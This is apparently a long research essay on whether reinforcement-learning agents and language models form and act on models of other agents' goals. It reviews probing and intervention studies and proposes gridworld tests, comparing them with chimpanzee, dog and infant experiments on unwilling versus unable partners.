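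Cao's explanation is that the direction that best reveals B's target may not be the one the policy responds to. For example, let b be +1 if B is going left and −1 if it is going right, and let n be an unrelated fluctuation. Suppose one unit in A's network contains b + n, another contains n, and the policy acts on their sum, b + 2n. A probe can read b perfectly by subtracting the second unit from the first. But adding the probe's direction raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum and the action don't change, even though the policy uses information about B's target.

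The same injection would also change the behaviour of a policy that acts only on the unit containing n, even though that policy makes no use of B's target. To show that a policy uses B's target, the injection has to cause the change in behaviour that a different belief about B would produce, not just any change.

In Cao's gridworld, it isn't obvious what that change would be. A had its own goal to reach regardless of what B did, so a different belief about B should at most have made A wait or take another route. The failed injection is therefore weak evidence that A ignored B's target.

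A and B also used the same network. Cao considers this a serious confound, because the target might be readable due to the shared weights rather than because A watched B. This worry seems a little too strong. Shared weights can't reveal B's private goal, and the probe did no better than chance at the start, so the information must have come from events during the game. But A had only learned to follow a partner that behaved exactly as A would have, so the probe's success doesn't show that A could read the target of a partner that behaved differently.

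Cao next tried Overcooked with ready-made networks, whose memory was a flat list of 64 numbers. Injecting the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. Cao could not tell why, because nothing in the list indicated where the dish was or who was holding it.

### Interventions that worked

The method came from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Bush, Chung and colleagues, who had much more success with it. They studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and used probes to read the network's own plans. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again, and from which side. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. Both probes predicted far better from the network's memory than from the raw board.

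Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the network took without intervention, and a longer one. To change its plan, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. When they changed the last layer, they succeeded in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. For the routes of boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

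Several differences could explain why this worked and Cao's injection didn't. A plan for one's own next steps is much closer to the network's output than a belief about where someone else is going. Bush and colleagues also suppressed the old plan at every step while adding the new one. The choice of layer matters too. In a nine-layer version of the network, probes for box plans were slightly more accurate on layer 8 than on layer 6, but changing layer 6 was much more effective. It would be sensible to try every layer next in Cao's experiment.

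The Sokoban work shows that a network trained only on reward can contain plans that it acts on, but Sokoban has no other actors to model. Bush and colleagues also trained a network on a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player along planned routes and flee after the player eats a pill. They report only preliminary results, from probes for the player's own path. Probing for the ghosts' paths would also be interesting, because the same ghost in the same place would have opposite goals before and after the player eats the pill.

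### Earlier networks and other players

Researchers had already found information about other players in networks. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a three-dimensional video game, where teams score by carrying the opponents' flag back to their own base. The researchers defined 200 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?", and fitted linear probes for the answers to 4.5 million situations. The agents' memory contained many of the answers. One unit was active exactly when the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

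However, a teammate can hold a flag whatever it intends to do next. Players could also see their team's flag status on the screen, so the unit may have responded to the display rather than to the teammate. The unit shows that reward can lead a network to track a present fact about a partner, but not that the network predicted what the partner would do.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes agents that learn by watching a demonstrator visit coloured spheres in the right order, then have to repeat the sequence from memory after the demonstrator disappears. A probe identified a "social neuron", a unit whose activity showed whether the demonstrator was present. An extra training objective had directly encouraged this by rewarding the network for reconstructing the demonstrator's position. In agents trained without that objective, the probe had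 low accuracy and no unit stood out.

The paper also reports "causal interventions" on these units, but of a different kind from the experiment on the disc. The researchers replaced the values of either the social neurons or all the other neurons with random ones, then measured how well the probe could still detect whether the demonstrator was there. They did not measure the agent's behavior, so the results show which units the probe relied on, but not whether the agent relied on them too.

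A behavioural test of the same agents is more informative. The researchers borrowed the "two-action task" from studies of imitation, in which half the subjects see one solution to a problem and half see another. The agents saw the demonstrator go round the spheres in one direction or the other, and they copied that direction in all 1,000 trials. The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, reports that they also kept repeating a wrong sequence after a demonstrator had shown it to them. The demonstrator clearly influenced the agents, but an agent can copy a route without knowing what it is for.

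### Networks trained to model a partner

Since reward may not be enough to make a network model its partners, some developers train it to do so directly. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) present one such method, LIAM, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An encoder network turns the agent's observations and actions so far into a short list of numbers, z. A decoder network has to reconstruct from z what the partner is currently observing and doing. The policy receives z as an additional input. The decoder is needed only in training, so the finished agent works from its own observations alone.

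In one game used to test LIAM, two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour. Each agent can see its partner's colour but not its own, and the two can exchange messages. After ten steps, LIAM's reconstructions of the partner's action, and of the agent's own colour as the partner saw it, were over 90% accurate. At step 7 of one episode, LIAM reconstructed the agent's colour as blue, and the agent moved towards the blue landmark. After further messages, the reconstruction changed to red, the true colour, and the agent turned towards the red landmark.

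Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games. In all three, its rewards were closer to those of a version with full access to the partner's observations and actions than to those of an ordinary policy with memory. This suggests that training on reward alone had not taught the ordinary policy some useful information about its partners. But the tests used the same ten partner policies as training, so the results don't show whether LIAM can model unfamiliar partners. A network can also reconstruct a partner's next action by learning a rule the partner follows, without representing the partner's goal.

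Other papers have reached similar conclusions about the limits of reward. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a network may discard information about teammates when it doesn't directly affect reward, and adds the task of predicting their movements and rewards. In *SkyNet* (2026), a linear probe for the total of an opponent's hidden cards did better than always guessing the average only in a network with additional prediction tasks, and even then explained just 17% of the variation.

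Such methods are most useful as a comparison when studying what policies learn by themselves. If a probe fails on an ordinary disc but succeeds on one trained to predict the triangle's target, the probe works and the architecture can hold the information. The ordinary disc either didn't learn the information or didn't learn it in a form that a linear probe can read.

### Controls for the disc

A better version of these experiments could adapt the junction test, with triangles that collect green in some games and yellow in others. The experimenter would read the disc's activations after the squares have changed places but before the triangle moves. At that moment, the triangle's position and motion don't show where it will go, but its orientation might, so it should face the same way every time. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) similarly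 hides orientation from the part of its network that estimates the partner's state.

Besides the untrained network that the junction test already calls for, the probe's accuracy needs two more comparisons:

- The same probe on the raw pictures, including those from the earlier trips, shows how much is readable without the network.
- A probe that receives only the disc's own next move shows how much the disc's plan gives away about the triangle.

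Only accuracy above all three is evidence that the disc learned to represent the triangle's target. Networks trained under different conditions are also useful for comparison. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), a study of Overcooked, compares its main network with one that has no memory, one trained with a single partner and one that could not influence its partners.

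Even a highly accurate probe might be reading only a triangle's destination rather than its goal. To check, the experimenter fits the probe to triangles, freezes it, and applies it to three new scenes. In the first, the only route to the green square starts in the direction of the yellow one. In the second, a grey crate slides along a fixed track to the green square, covering the same cells as a triangle would. In the third, a conveyor belt carries a green-collecting triangle to the yellow square. The disc has encountered belts in training, but only with crates on them.

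| What the probe reads | Route to green starts towards yellow | Crate slides to green | Belt carries green-seeker to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current direction | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
| Final position | Green | Green | Yellow |
| Goal | Green | No better than chance | Green |

A probe fitted to triangles might fail on crates only because the network stores information about crates elsewhere, so the experimenter should fit a second probe to crates. If the second probe can read where the crates are going, the disc keeps track of them but represents their destinations differently from the triangle's.

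The last step is to change the triangle's target in the disc's memory from green to yellow and see which square the disc goes to. As Cao's experiment shows, the task must allow a clear prediction of the result. The disc could learn two games, with the floor colour indicating which one it is playing. On a white floor, it earns a point for covering the square that the triangle leaves free, much as in the landmark task. On a black floor, it earns a point for reaching the triangle's square first. If the disc uses the changed target, it should switch from yellow to green on the white floor and from green to yellow on the black one. If the change merely attracts the disc to yellow squares, it would go to yellow on both floors.

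*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies a similar standard to a model that predicts other agents. It argues that accuracy in attributing mental states is not enough to establish a causal representation. It edits the belief or desire that the model attributes to an agent, gives a simulated agent the same edited state, and checks whether the model's new prediction matches the goal that agent would pursue. Because the triangle is scripted, the experimenter can do the same check for the disc by running the script with yellow as its target and comparing the disc's response with the best response to that triangle.

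If the disc doesn't respond, the experimenter should repeat the change at every step and in every layer, always alongside a random change of the same size. The experimenter should also try replacing the disc's entire memory with one from a game that differed only in which colour the triangle had collected, because this test doesn't depend on the probe having found the right direction. If replacing the memory makes no difference on either floor, the disc isn't using what it saw the triangle do.

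## Whether driving policies and language-model players act on what they predict

The disc's world exists only for the experiment, so its task can make the right response to each prediction obvious. Researchers who study larger systems have less control over the task. In 2026, four groups looked for predictions about other actors in such systems and tested whether the systems acted on them. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues) studied simulated cars. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu) and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari) studied language models playing games. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues) studied language models given joint tasks in a virtual house.

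| Study | System | Training | What the researchers read | How they tested its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Three driving networks | One by reinforcement learning, two by imitation | Another car's future position | Changed it and read the network's own plan |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Three language models | Text, then tuning to follow instructions | An opponent's habit, or a hidden fact | Changed it and recorded the next action |
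| Lorè and colleagues | Two language models | Text, then tuning to follow instructions | An intention the partner had stated | Removed it at every choice and replayed ten rounds |
| Juneja and colleagues | Seven language models | Text, then further tuning | What a partner knows | Compared the model's answers with its success in the task |

Tuning a language model often includes some reinforcement learning, but none of these models received extra training on the games or tasks in the studies. None of the four groups decoded a goal that a network had clearly inferred from another actor's behaviour, though one condition in the game experiments came close.

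### Predicting where other cars will be

Jeon and colleagues used traffic scenes recorded by the company Waymo. Their reinforcement learning policy learned in simulation by driving among copies of itself. One of the two imitating networks copies the movements of recorded drivers, and the other predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. The researchers divided a 100-metre square around the car into 64 cells and trained linear probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later.

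The table compares the reinforcement learning policy after training on 1,000 scenes and on 10,000. The probes' scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows how much higher they score than similar probes on the raw input.

| | 1,000 scenes | 10,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with other vehicles | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Probe's lead: other vehicle in one second | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| Probe's lead: other vehicle in four seconds | 0.068 | −0.008 |
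| Probe's lead: the policy's own car in four seconds | 0.157 | 0.277 |

As the policy became much safer, other cars' future positions became harder to predict from its activations. The policy may not need to know where other cars will be in four seconds because it can correct its course ten times a second.

A motion model could account for most of what the probes found. After 10,000 scenes, the probe's lead when predicting one second ahead was 8 percentage points for vehicles driving straight but only 3.5 for turning vehicles, where knowing the destination would help most. The paper also lists the other vehicles' goal positions among the policy's inputs. This may be a mistake, because the list omits their current positions. If the list is accurate, the policy did not need to infer where the other vehicles were heading.

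In scenes that ended in a crash, the probe's signal near the car rose clearly only in the last second. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies register the dangerous vehicle too late. But crashes are a biased sample, because a policy that registered the danger early would usually have avoided the crash. The analysis should also include near misses.

The researchers also removed other vehicles at random, which should make driving easier. But when there were no other vehicles, the policies went off the road more often. They had apparently learned to use traffic as a cue to something else, perhaps where the road goes. A policy can use such a cue without representing where other drivers want to go.

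To intervene, the researchers added the probe's direction for a chosen cell to the activations representing another vehicle, then used a second probe to read the policy's plan for its own car. In 53 cases, they changed the prediction in a way that should have made the reinforcement learning policy change its route or speed, and its plan changed suitably in 32. In five other cases, they corrected a wrong prediction, and the plan improved every time. The two imitating networks responded in 36 of 59 cases and 40 of 64. The paper shows the effect of random predictions in a few examples but gives no success rate for them, so it is hard to tell how far 32 out of 53 exceeds chance. The researchers also didn't have the cars follow the altered plans, so we don't know whether the cars would have steered differently.

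### Knowing an opponent's habits

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, whose activations anyone can inspect. In their simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and the prompt lists the points for every combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, whatever the model does. The model reads a record of up to 30 rounds and must answer with a single letter.

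Probes on the model's activations estimated the opponent's choice probabilities more accurately than the model did when asked. These probabilities describe the opponent's habit, and estimating them is close to counting how often the opponent has chosen A, so a probe on the raw record of play did nearly as well. In other games, the probes decoded hidden facts, such as an opponent's card in poker.

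The models made poor use of this information. On a scale where random choices score 0 and a player who knows the opponent's exact probabilities scores 100, Llama's own play scored 34, while always choosing the best reply to the estimate in its activations would have scored about 97. Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best reply, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but its probabilities were much less extreme when the best reply was B. Putting the estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably improve the scores.

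The researchers also changed the estimate of the opponent's habit by adding the probe's direction to the activations, which influenced play, but not strongly. In about 70% of trials, the models' choices moved towards how they play when the opponent really has that habit, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about chance.

The estimates also became less responsive to new evidence as a game went on. Suppose an opponent chooses A either 28% or 63% of the time, depending on its type. Each A should multiply the odds of the 63% type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, however long the game has lasted. The estimates in Llama's activations changed by about the right amount in the early rounds but too little later.

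An opponent's payoffs are the closest thing to a goal in this study. In one condition, the prompt gives two possible payoff tables, and the opponent's choices are the only clue to which one applies. Probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the prompt stated each type's habits, but accuracy sometimes fell close to the 50% expected from guessing when the prompt gave payoff tables. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to combine several steps of reasoning.

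Weaker evidence may also have contributed. In the sample prompt for this condition, an opponent who plays optimally chooses A 51% of the time under one payoff table and 70% under the other. After 15 rounds, a perfect reasoner would identify the opponent's type only about 78% of the time, compared with 92% for opponents who choose A 28% or 63% of the time. A fair test of whether models can infer what an opponent wants needs payoffs that lead to clearly different choices.

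The larger models still chose the best reply more often in this condition than in the easier ones. They may have chosen an action directly from the record without identifying the opponent's type, as a player following the sceptic's behaviour rule would. But the higher rate may also mean very little, because both replies are equally good against an opponent who mixes A and B optimally.

### Letting the game run on

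Measuring only the next action is enough if the other player never reacts, but drivers and most opponents do, so changing one action can alter everything that follows. In the prisoner's dilemma that Lorè and colleagues used, two players get 3 points each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. If only one chooses B, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both players start with A and then copy each other's last move, each earns 30 points over ten rounds. If an intervention makes one of them choose B in round three, that player gains 2 points in that round. But the partner copies the B, and the two take turns choosing B until the end, so the player finishes with 26 points, 4 fewer than without the intervention. A test that stopped after round three would show only the 2-point gain.

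Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small language models play this and three similar games for ten rounds. In half the games, the players exchanged a short message before each choice. Players switched from their previous choice 64% of the time without messages and 19% with them.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers recorded the activations of two models, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3, after the partner announced one of two intentions. It would either pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or put its own score first. The average difference between the two sets of activations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d. They then removed this direction from the activations h at every choice of action,

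h′ = h − (h · d)d,

and let the games continue with whatever the players did next. Removing it from layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. The model was still confident in each choice, but it kept alternating between A and B.

The effect of the direction d on a single choice poorly predicted its effect during play. Adding d in layer 26 of Qwen changed the model's immediate preference more than adding it in layer 20, but removing d during play reliably increased switching only in layer 20. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers deleted the partner's latest message before adding d but left the messages in place when removing it.

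The experiment also didn't include removing a random direction as a control, so general disruption may explain some of the extra switching. The two announcements favour different actions, so d may represent "choose A" rather than anything about the partner. Since the partner had stated its intention, the model didn't have to infer it. A more specific test would check whether removing d stops players from responding differently to partners who announce different intentions.

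Messages reduced switching even when their content had nothing to do with the partner. In a separate test, the researchers kept the earlier rounds fixed and changed only the latest message. Four unrelated sentences, beginning with "The sky is blue", reduced Falcon's expected switching by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the partner's real message. For Qwen, the unrelated sentences reduced it by 7.4 points and the real message by 12.9.

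The driving experiment also needs a full replay in which the other cars can react. Two cars may swerve to avoid each other and end up on the same side of the road, so a plan that looks safe when decoded with a probe could still lead to a crash. Replaying the recorded traffic around the altered car would not reveal this, because the recorded cars would keep to their original paths.

For the disc, a full replay requires a triangle that responds to it, for example by turning back when the disc blocks its way. The experimenter changes the triangle's target in the disc's memory and plays each game in three ways:

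1. Stop after the disc's next move.
2. Let the game continue, but make the triangle repeat its moves from the unaltered game.
3. Let the game continue with the triangle reacting.

A difference in the disc's score between the last two versions is due to the triangle's reactions. For instance, the disc might lose a race only because the triangle took advantage of its mistake. Random changes of the same size again serve as the control. The experimenter also needs many pairs of games, because chance events can differ once two games diverge.

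### Answering questions about a partner and acting on the answers

Language models can state what they think a partner knows, so researchers can compare their answers with their actions. Juneja and colleagues created 300 tasks, most of them for two or three characters in a virtual house. Each character can enter only some rooms, has some private information and can send only a few messages. In one task, a character opens a fridge, and others need to know it is open. After each run, the researchers ask the model what another character knows. They call correct answers *literal* theory of mind and success in the task *functional* theory of mind.

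The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for four of the seven models.

| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: answering | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

The paper emphasises that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the seven models averaged 45% on the questions. The lack of three straight successes adds little information beyond the averages, because if all the tasks were equally difficult, a model with a 6.7% success rate would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 3,300.

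How the tasks were written also affects the gap between answering and acting. An AI system wrote them from examples. For the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that models had failed, which selected for tasks that are hard to complete but not for questions that are hard to answer. On the standard tasks, where 80% of the examples were failures, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering.

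The questions also come at the end of the game, when a model may have learned something it needed ten turns earlier. Completing a task can require several good decisions in a row, and a model that used its knowledge correctly 60% of the time would get five in a row right in about 8% of runs. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by pausing the game when a character has to decide whom to tell, then asking the question in one copy of the game and letting the model act in another.

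Still, the failures suggest that the models have a real weakness in handling who knows what. The researchers accepted a task only if models could complete it when every character had all the private information, so the failures are unlikely to come from trouble acting in the virtual house. They read 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, a character shared a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, a character completed an action but never made sure that the partner who needed to know had found out. The tested models are no longer the strongest, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The tasks also measure how well models track what a partner knows, not how well they infer what it wants.

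### Goal models learned from text

The disc starts with random weights and can acquire a goal model only if having one raises its reward. A language model learns from text in which people constantly explain actions by goals. When a character in a story goes to the kitchen for a glass, finds the door locked and walks around through the garden, a network can predict the next sentence better if it represents what the character wants. Learning to predict text could therefore produce a goal model before the network plays any games.

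The four studies provide little direct evidence for this. Sobotka and colleagues found similar patterns in versions of their models that had not been tuned to follow instructions, so learning to predict text is probably enough for estimating habits and hidden facts. Only their condition with payoff tables concerned what an opponent wants, and its results were weak. Language models probably inherit some kind of goal model, since they can explain a character's motives in a story they have never seen, but they may not use it when choosing a move.

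This inheritance makes language models hard to compare with animals. Their training text may include descriptions of the classic experiments on chimpanzees and infants, and the right answers, so those experiments are not held-out tests. It is rarely clear how chimpanzees could have learned the sceptic's rules, such as the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, but a language model may have read them.

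If the disc passed the junction test, that would show that reward alone can produce a goal model. If a language model passed, that would show that learning from human descriptions can help produce one, but it would be weak evidence about animals, which don't read. Unlike the disc, though, animals don't learn everything from reward. Human newborns already prefer to look at faces, and evolution may have prepared chimpanzees to treat other animals as agents. So if the disc failed, that would not show that an animal needs language to model goals.

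Chimpanzees also can't answer questions about what a rival knows, so all the evidence about them comes from what they do and where they look. The fair comparison is therefore with a language model's actions rather than its answers.

An experiment could measure what training on text contributes. The experimenter would describe the junction to a language model using only coordinates and invented symbols, without words such as "wants". The model and a randomly initialized network of the same design would both learn the training layouts from reward, then take the held-out test with the wall and the passage. The language model will probably learn everything faster, so the experimenter has to compare its advantage across actors. If text has given it a goal model and not just general skill, its advantage should be larger for triangles that pursue a square than for crates that follow a track. The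 tracks should be as long and winding as the triangles' routes. Otherwise, the language model's advantage might be larger for triangles only because their routes are more complicated.

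## Telling a partner who will not help from one who cannot

When a partner fails to deliver something, the best response depends on the reason. If a locked door stopped the partner and someone then unlocks it, waiting for another attempt makes sense. If the partner preferred to take the delivery elsewhere, waiting is probably useless. The recipient gets nothing in either case, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the partner was unable or unwilling to help. *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (Call, Hare and colleagues, 2004) tested whether chimpanzees respond to this difference.

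### Teasing and clumsiness

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment in which an experimenter repeatedly passed fruit to a chimpanzee through a small hole in a transparent panel. On occasional test trials, which came in nine versions, the fruit never arrived. In three versions, the experimenter was unwilling to give it: he stared at the food without offering it, ate it himself, or teased the chimpanzee with it. Each of these was matched with two versions in which he made similar movements while trying to hand the food over. To match the teasing, he either dropped the food so that it rolled back to him or tried to force it through a hole that was too small.

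The twelve chimpanzees left earlier and showed more begging and similar behaviour when the experimenter was unwilling. Tomasello, who was on the team, concludes that they understood the goal behind each action, regardless of how the action looked. But neither measure distinguished teasing from both kinds of inability. *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chimpanzees begged more during teasing than when an obstacle stopped the food, but not reliably more than when the experimenter dropped it. They left sooner during teasing than after dropping, but not reliably sooner than when there was an obstacle.

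Human infants, capuchin monkeys and horses also react differently to unwilling and unable partners. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues found in *Unwilling versus unable* that infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient with an adult who was unwilling to give them a toy than with one who was unable, while six-month-olds showed no difference. Six capuchins and 21 horses distinguished teasing from dropping. The capuchins did so when a person performed the actions but not when rods did.

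Völter and colleagues ran the experiment with 48 pet dogs. An experimenter moved a slice of sausage up to a hole, then pulled it back, dropped it down a ramp on her own side, or pushed it against a transparent cover over the hole. Each dog had four 30-second trials of each type. The dogs spent more time away from the experimenter when she teased them by pulling the food back than when she dropped it. But they stayed away longest when the hole was covered, although she was then trying to feed them. They also tried to reach her from the side, where there was only wire mesh.

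A willing person behind a blocked hole can't deliver anything, so even an animal that fully understood her intention would have good reason to leave. How long the animal waits therefore doesn't reliably show what it understands. To measure whether it recognises her willingness, the experimenter has to remove the obstacle and then see whether the animal waits.

Völter and colleagues also tested whether dogs remember who was unwilling. One person teased 48 new dogs with food, and another clumsily dropped it. The teaser now moved her hand back and down, much as if she were dropping something, and the dogs still stayed away from her longer. But afterwards, only 47% of the dogs that made a choice went to the clumsy person first, and they chose the bowl she pointed to 46% of the time. Both people had fed the dogs between test trials, which may have erased any preference. In an earlier study by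 Povinelli and colleagues, chimpanzees likewise showed no preference between a person who spilled their juice by accident and one who poured it out on purpose. An animal may therefore react to a failed action without using it to predict what that person will do next.

### The same movement for a different reason

Teasing and dropping look different, so a behaviour rule could explain the dogs' reactions. Dogs often get to eat food that people drop, but seldom food that people snatch away.

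Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, made the experimenter's movements as similar as possible in the unwilling and blocked conditions. In both, she moved a treat towards a gap between two partitions, then put it down on her own side. The gap was open in the unwilling condition and closed in the blocked one. In a third condition, she dropped the food. The 51 dogs could walk around the partition and take the food. On average, 43% of each dog's total waiting time before doing so came in the unwilling condition, 32% when she dropped the food and 25% in the blocked condition. The longer wait when she was unwilling suggests that the dogs recognised this and hesitated to take food she meant to keep.

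But the experimenter said "ha-ha!" when unwilling, "oops!" when clumsy and "oh!" when blocked, so the dogs could have responded to her voice. Closing the gap also gave the dogs a reason to walk around the partition, whatever she wanted. Twelve dogs did so in response to the closing itself, so the researchers had to repeat the preparation for the trial.

In *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’* (Canteloup and Meunier, 2017), an experimenter moved a raisin back and forth in front of 15 Tonkean macaques, with the feeding hole either open (unwilling) or covered (unable). Her hand movements and pattern of glances were the same in both conditions. The monkeys spent 35% of the trial trying to grab the raisin when the hole was open and 14% when it was covered. Canteloup and Meunier rightly argue that simple reading of her movements can't explain this difference, but grabbing is also more useful when the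 hole is open. Threats would be better evidence, and they were more common with the open hole, but they took up only 0.48% of the time, or about a seventh of a second per trial. Canteloup and Meunier also point out that a rule that food behind a physical barrier is out of reach would explain the results without referring to intentions.

Once the hand movements matched, the conditions still differed visibly at the hole. Buttelmann and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the whole test scene the same and varying only what happened before it. In one of their experiments, which Tomasello describes, a person sat feeding a chimpanzee, with a second bucket of food some metres away. When the person stood up and turned towards the bucket, chimpanzees usually rushed there first. They stayed put longer if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from that direction, or if someone had thrown the person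 a clipboard that landed short. They are unlikely to have learned a rule about clipboards, but the event may have distracted them.

To recognise that a partner is unable to help, an observer must also attribute the failure to the right cause. In *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?*, Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026) had dogs watch two people try to open two gates. For 20 dogs, one person opened both gates and the other opened neither. For another 20, both people opened the same gate and failed to open the other. Each person then stood at a gate while the dog's owner called from behind the fence. The dogs did not use the demonstrations to choose the competent person or the working gate. This is weak evidence that they can't, because each dog chose only twice and had already walked through both gates before the demonstrations. In *Popperian Dogs*, Huber (2026) reviews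 the wider evidence and is more favourable about dogs' ability to work out what people want, but acknowledges that the findings are mixed.

### A door that opens before the choice

A version for the disc can remove the obstacle before the measurement and match the movements exactly. The disc sits in a room with a green square and a door to the corridor beside it. A yellow square lies at the east end of the corridor. A triangle starts at the west end with a parcel and takes it to the square of its preferred colour, or to the other square if it can't reach that one. The disc earns one point when a parcel reaches its room. The triangle is "willing" only in the sense that its own goal leads it to the disc's room.

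1. In the "cannot" condition, the door is locked, and the triangle walks past it to the yellow square. In the "will not" condition, the door is open, and the triangle makes exactly the same walk.
2. The triangle goes back for a second parcel. In both conditions, the door is now shut for a few steps and then opens.
3. The disc chooses between waiting in the room, which costs 0.1 points, and leaving for good, which earns 0.25. The game ends as soon as it has chosen.

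The disc sees the same scene in both conditions when it chooses, so any difference in its choices must come from its memory of the first trip.

Suppose half of all triangles prefer green, and a triangle that can reach both squares goes to its preferred one 90% of the time. If the door was locked, both kinds of triangle would have gone to yellow. The trip therefore reveals nothing, and the chance that this triangle prefers green is still 50%. The chance that it brings the next parcel to the disc is

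0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

so waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.40 points. If the door was open, a triangle that prefers green would have walked past it only 10% of the time, compared with 90% for one that prefers yellow. The chance that this one prefers green falls to 10%, and the chance of a delivery is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Waiting is then worth only 0.08. The disc should wait if the door was locked and leave if it was open.

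The chimpanzees had more reason to wait, because the experimenter had already fed them. If the disc had previously seen the triangle choose green freely, the chance of a delivery would be 82% after a locked door and 50% after an open one. The reward for leaving would then have to be between 0.40 and 0.72 for the test to work.

Training the disc by letting it play this game thousands of times with both kinds of triangle would spoil the test. Waiting would earn an average of 0.40 after a locked door and 0.08 after an open one, so the disc could simply learn the behaviour rule "wait if the door was locked".

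Training should therefore keep locked doors and repeated trips in separate games, so that the disc first sees a second trip after a locked door in the test. In some games, there are no doors, the triangle makes several deliveries, and the disc decides after each one whether to wait. The disc can learn from these that triangles usually stick to one colour. In other games, some doors are locked, the triangle makes a single trip, and the disc earns a point for waiting on the right mat, as in the junction test. From these, the disc can learn that a triangle goes to its second choice when a locked door blocks the way to its first.

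A third test scene helps detect whether the disc is following a rule about the door. Before the first delivery, the disc watches the triangle choose yellow in an open hall, where the disc can't earn anything. The rest is the same as in the "cannot" condition. Since the triangle probably prefers yellow, the disc should leave even though the door was locked.

| Scene | Chance of a delivery | Value of waiting | Goal model | Rule: leave if the last parcel went to yellow | Rule: wait if the door was locked |
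|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 50% | 0.40 | Wait | Leave | Wait |
| Door open | 18% | 0.08 | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Triangle chose yellow earlier, then door locked | 18% | 0.08 | Leave | Leave | Wait |

The first row matters because the disc is likely to learn the rule about the last parcel from the games without doors. In the matched control, a crate carries the parcels along a fixed track to the yellow square. Opening the door doesn't change the track, so the disc should leave in every scene. If the disc also leaves in every scene with the triangle, it might only have forgotten that the door was locked. The experimenter can check this with separate games in which the disc has to go to one of two cells depending on whether a door was locked earlier.

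No published experiment seems to require a reinforcement learning policy to tell a partner who will not help from one who cannot. The nearest equivalent is the part of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark in which walls enclose the object an actor prefers, but the networks in that study only watched and made predictions.

### What a goal model adds to cooperation

How much a disc could gain in the door test by understanding its partner depends on how often locked doors cause failed deliveries. Leaving after every failure earns 0.25 each time. Waiting only when the door was locked earns 0.15 more on those occasions. If locked doors cause half of all failures, the average rises 30%, from 0.25 to 0.325. If they cause one failure in twenty, it rises only 3%, and training may provide too little incentive to learn the distinction.

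A disc with the rule about locked doors earns as much as a disc with a goal model, unless it has other evidence of what the triangle prefers. In the third scene of the test, the disc with the rule loses 0.17 points each time, because it waits for 0.08 instead of leaving with 0.25. Cooperation therefore favors a goal model over the simpler rule only if such cases are common enough, and varied enough that the disc can't learn a separate exception for each.

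Partners that have trained together can often coordinate without modelling each other's goals. Two cooks who always pass each other on the right won't collide, even if neither knows where the other is going. But such conventions can fail with a new partner, as they did for the agents with favourite landmarks.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) made this weakness well known using Overcooked, a game in which players cook and deliver soup together in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with people. Agents trained with a network that imitated recorded human play did better with people. This improvement doesn't require a goal model, since an agent can learn what people usually do in a particular kitchen without representing why they do it.

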